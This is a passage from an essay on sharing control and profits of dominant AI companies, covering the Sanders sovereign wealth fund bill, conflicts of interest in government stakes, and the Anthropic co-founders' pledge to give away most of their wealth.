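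The Sanders bill is the only one of these arrangements designed to share control as well as money. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it considered harmful. The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. If one of the companies came to dominate the world economy, these seven people would have enormous power over it, and nobody outside the United States would have a say in choosing them.

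Votes also protect the fund's income. A company's directors normally decide whether to pay a dividend, and a fund with 5% of the shares could not force them to pay one. AGI Corp could reinvest all its profits for decades, and citizens would receive nothing even as the fund's shares rose in value. A fund with half the votes could at least bargain for dividends.

Owning shares may make a government a worse supervisor. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculated that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and pointed out that the government would gain by helping the company grow. Members of Parliament who held shares in the East India Company had the same conflict of interest. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want public stakes as insurance against regulation,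 Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. If giving up a 5% stake made the government unwilling to restrain a company, the company would gain more than it lost.

A government would find it much easier to obtain shares before a company became dominant, while the company still needed permits, contracts and political goodwill. Even now, the Sanders bill has poor prospects. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it in June as unlikely to pass under a Republican Congress, and the Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

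### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Amodei linked the pledge to his fear of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". A month later, according to Fortune, he told an interviewer that power was concentrating "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that this made him at least somewhat uncomfortable.

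The pledge could produce some of the largest charitable gifts in history without doing much to share a dominant company's profits, because it covers only the founders' wealth and not other shareholders'. The founders would also choose the causes and the timing, and nobody can make them give unless they have signed binding contracts. The pledge needed no law or agreement with competitors, so the founders could make it at once, and other founders could copy it.

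In January Amodei wrote that people at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". Anthropic's co-founders could give away every dollar they own without affecting who controls the company, because they would keep the votes from their special share, which carries no right to profits.
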